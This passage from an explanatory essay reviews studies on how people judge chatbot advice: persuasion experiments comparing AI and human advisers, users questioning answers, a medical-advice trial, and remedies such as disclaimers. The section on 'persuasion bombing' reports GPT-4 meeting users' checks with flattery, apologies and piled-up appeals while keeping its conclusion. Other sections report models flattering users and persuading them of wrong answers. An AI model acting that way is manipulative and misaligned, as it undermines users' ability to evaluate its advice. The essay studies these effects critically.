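In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people to change their answer to the last question, compared with 17% for hints. A good record seems to have helped both about equally. In conversations with feedback, the odds of following an adviser that had always been right were about eight times the odds of following one that had always been wrong. For hints with feedback, the ratio was about five. The experiment was too small to tell whether these ratios really differ. People may simply have learned how often the adviser was right, without forming any bond with it in conversation.

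In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from other participants and the rest got it from OpenAI's GPT-5. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time, including questions on which they had agreed from the start. The model was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the record made little or no difference to how persuasive the human advisers were.

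The human advisers' explanations may have cancelled the benefit of their past accuracy. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". The model's messages were also about four times as long, and 94% of the people who talked to it recognised it as an AI. People may have thought a machine was more likely than a stranger to stay accurate.

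### When true claims had an advantage

A reader without feedback could still avoid mistakes if false claims were harder to defend. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last questions from all four experiments, leaving out those where the adviser's record determined whether its answer was right. Models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one.

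The advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% sure of the original answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% sure. Nearly all of it came from people who were confidently right and kept their answer when the model disagreed. People who were confidently wrong changed their answer almost as readily as those who were unsure.

Readers also needed an explanation to favour true claims over false ones. On the first four questions of the third experiment, people without feedback adopted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones after a conversation. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. An explanation gives a knowledgeable reader something to check, as the experiments with logic questions also suggested.

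Part of the advantage may be due to the models, which occasionally gave up while defending a wrong answer. This happened most often when they had to deny that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its tenth-day size on day nine. Without the conversations in which a model gave up, the overall advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained. But a model may give up because the user has argued well, so excluding these conversations could also hide a real advantage.

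On the last question of the fourth experiment, people adopted 78% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. By the formulas given earlier, *d*′ is 0.44 and *c* is −0.55 for the model, while *d*′ is 0.83 and *c* is +0.03 for human advisers. People leaned towards accepting the model's answers but had no such leaning with human advisers. The difference in *d*′ could be due to chance.

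This protection rarely applies to the questions people bring to a chatbot. Participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

### Learning without feedback

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that people can become more resistant to persuasion without receiving feedback. The paper is another version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

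In the main experiment, 1,242 Americans took part in a ten-question quiz as quiz takers or persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10.

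| Share of questions answered correctly | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders on the first question, but its advantage shrank by about a point with each later question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers did not see the correct answers until the end.

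Quiz takers seem to have learned from arguments they recognised as wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues looked at cases in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. After such a case, people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same pattern did not appear with human persuaders. It should have appeared there too if part of the drop arose because knowledgeable people might resist a persuader both before and after catching a mistake.

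The difference between the two designs probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Jones and colleagues. The quiz questions were fairly easy, so people could use their own knowledge to judge the persuader. Someone who is right 70% of the time will disagree with a persuader on about 70% of the questions where it is wrong and 30% of those where it is right, which made disagreement a useful warning.

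Jones and colleagues removed that warning by starting with four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two incorrect ones, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. A participant without feedback therefore saw each adviser agree twice and disagree twice.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues could also have missed a change as small as the one Schoenegger and colleagues found. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it became about 1.6 points less persuasive per question, or about 6 points over four questions. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the comparison between good and bad models without feedback has a margin of error of about 20 points. The quiz takers also had money at stake, which may have made them more attentive.

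Both results are consistent with the idea that people slowly become more cautious when they can recognise a model's mistakes for themselves. If so, experience with a chatbot should help most on subjects the user already knows. A pharmacist could learn a chatbot's weaknesses from its answers about medicines, but the woman asking about grapefruit would need someone to point out its mistakes.

### Questioning the chatbot

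A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it for justification. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often people do this in two large collections of real conversations. Of 368,644 replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer.

These users had chosen to share their conversations, a language model sorted their replies, and the records don't show who looked something up elsewhere. Scrutiny was uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

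It is unclear whether questioning one answer makes users more likely to question the next. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, largely because some conversations were contentious throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from a 3-point decrease to an 8-point increase, depending on the method.

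Questioning the model may also lead to more persuasion instead of a correction. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work while using it to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation. It first added statistics and other support, then apologised and flattered the user while keeping the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it combined more kinds of appeal, such as step-by-step calculations and talk of what "we" had achieved. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, presumably the larger group from which the 72 came.

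Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. A model asked to validate its recommendation may reasonably give more reasons for it, as a student would. Walsh and Stackpole also don't say how many consultants changed their minds because of the extra rhetoric, so their accounts are better evidence of how the model replied than of how its replies affected people.

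Jones and colleagues found that, among people who disagreed with a model, those it flattered in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of being persuaded, after adjusting for how they had opened the conversation. The study did not assign flattery at random, so it may have appeared more often with people who were already wavering.

The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral, academic answers, and having a separate model criticise the output. That separate model can also be misled, because plausible explanations also made models accept more wrong answers in the experiment by Cai and colleagues. Checking facts outside the chat at least brings in evidence that the first model did not write.

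### Losing good advice

People can also do badly because they get too little from a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a trial of 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Participants read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

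When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

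Some of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. The models' advice also varied with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

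Participants also left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Participants' choices were therefore only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. The models may have done better partly because they listed more conditions, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one.

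Someone who accepted every suggestion would have included more relevant conditions, but also many irrelevant ones, so greater trust would not have been enough. Participants needed help to describe the medical problem fully and to tell good suggestions from bad. One explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions.

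Models playing patients did not reproduce these difficulties. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the ten cases were unrelated to the human participants' scores. The participants were imagining an illness, and the trial used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do.

### Which remedies improve discernment

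A remedy may help people tell good advice from bad, or it may only make them less willing to accept any advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies with 400 people and measured both effects. Participants answered two hard law school entrance questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again.

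One group saw a disclaimer under every piece of advice reminding them to verify it. Another group saw words highlighted in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, so the colours do not necessarily mark doubtful facts. A third group read the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The control group saw ordinary advice.

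Bo and colleagues considered only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. They divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. This ratio can mislead because it can rise when people merely become stricter. In the earlier example of polished answers, the ratio was 80/60 = 1.33 for the plain versions and 90/76 = 1.18 for the polished ones, although *d*′ was almost the same.

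On the law school questions, only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio. With it, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, so they had not simply become stricter. The highlighting and the missing answer significantly reduced reliance on bad advice. People also followed less of the good advice in those two cases, but that drop could be due to chance. On the jars, none of the three improved the ratio.

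The disclaimer is therefore the only one of the three with evidence that it improved discernment, and that evidence comes from two questions. Each group gave roughly 170 usable judgements on those questions, so the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.2. The same disclaimer appeared under every answer, so it could help only by making people read more carefully. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a permanent notice.

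None of the remedies detectably changed how many questions people finally got right. Across all groups, the share of correct answers to the law school questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, the share would have reached 62.1%, so they achieved only about two fifths of the possible gain. People also took significantly longer to deal with the advice when it left out the final answer.

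Another common suggestion is to answer before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues had everyone do this, including the control group, so their experiment cannot show whether it helps. Biswas and Lin cite research in which making people think before they take advice could reduce overreliance but required more effort. But in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had already answered the last question correctly and with great confidence, and a model still talked 44% of those who received no feedback out of their answer. A first answer is mainly useful as something to compare the advice with, and how much that helps depends on what the reader knows.

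Checking sources can help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones because it gives them information about the particular answer, but they need a source to check. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers used wording that suggested outside support, such as a mention of research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. A hand check suggested that about a third of the answers with such wording did not appeal to an outside authority, and the saved records may have lost some links. Even so, appeals to outside authority were far more common than web addresses.

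When most answers are right, finding a mistake takes a lot of checking. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, a reader who checks answers at random will find one mistake in about every 33. At three minutes per check, each mistake takes about an hour and forty minutes to find. The woman with the simvastatin can do much better by checking only the claim that would let her keep drinking her juice. She could probably settle it with the leaflet in the box or a call to her pharmacist in less time than another conversation with the chatbot would take.
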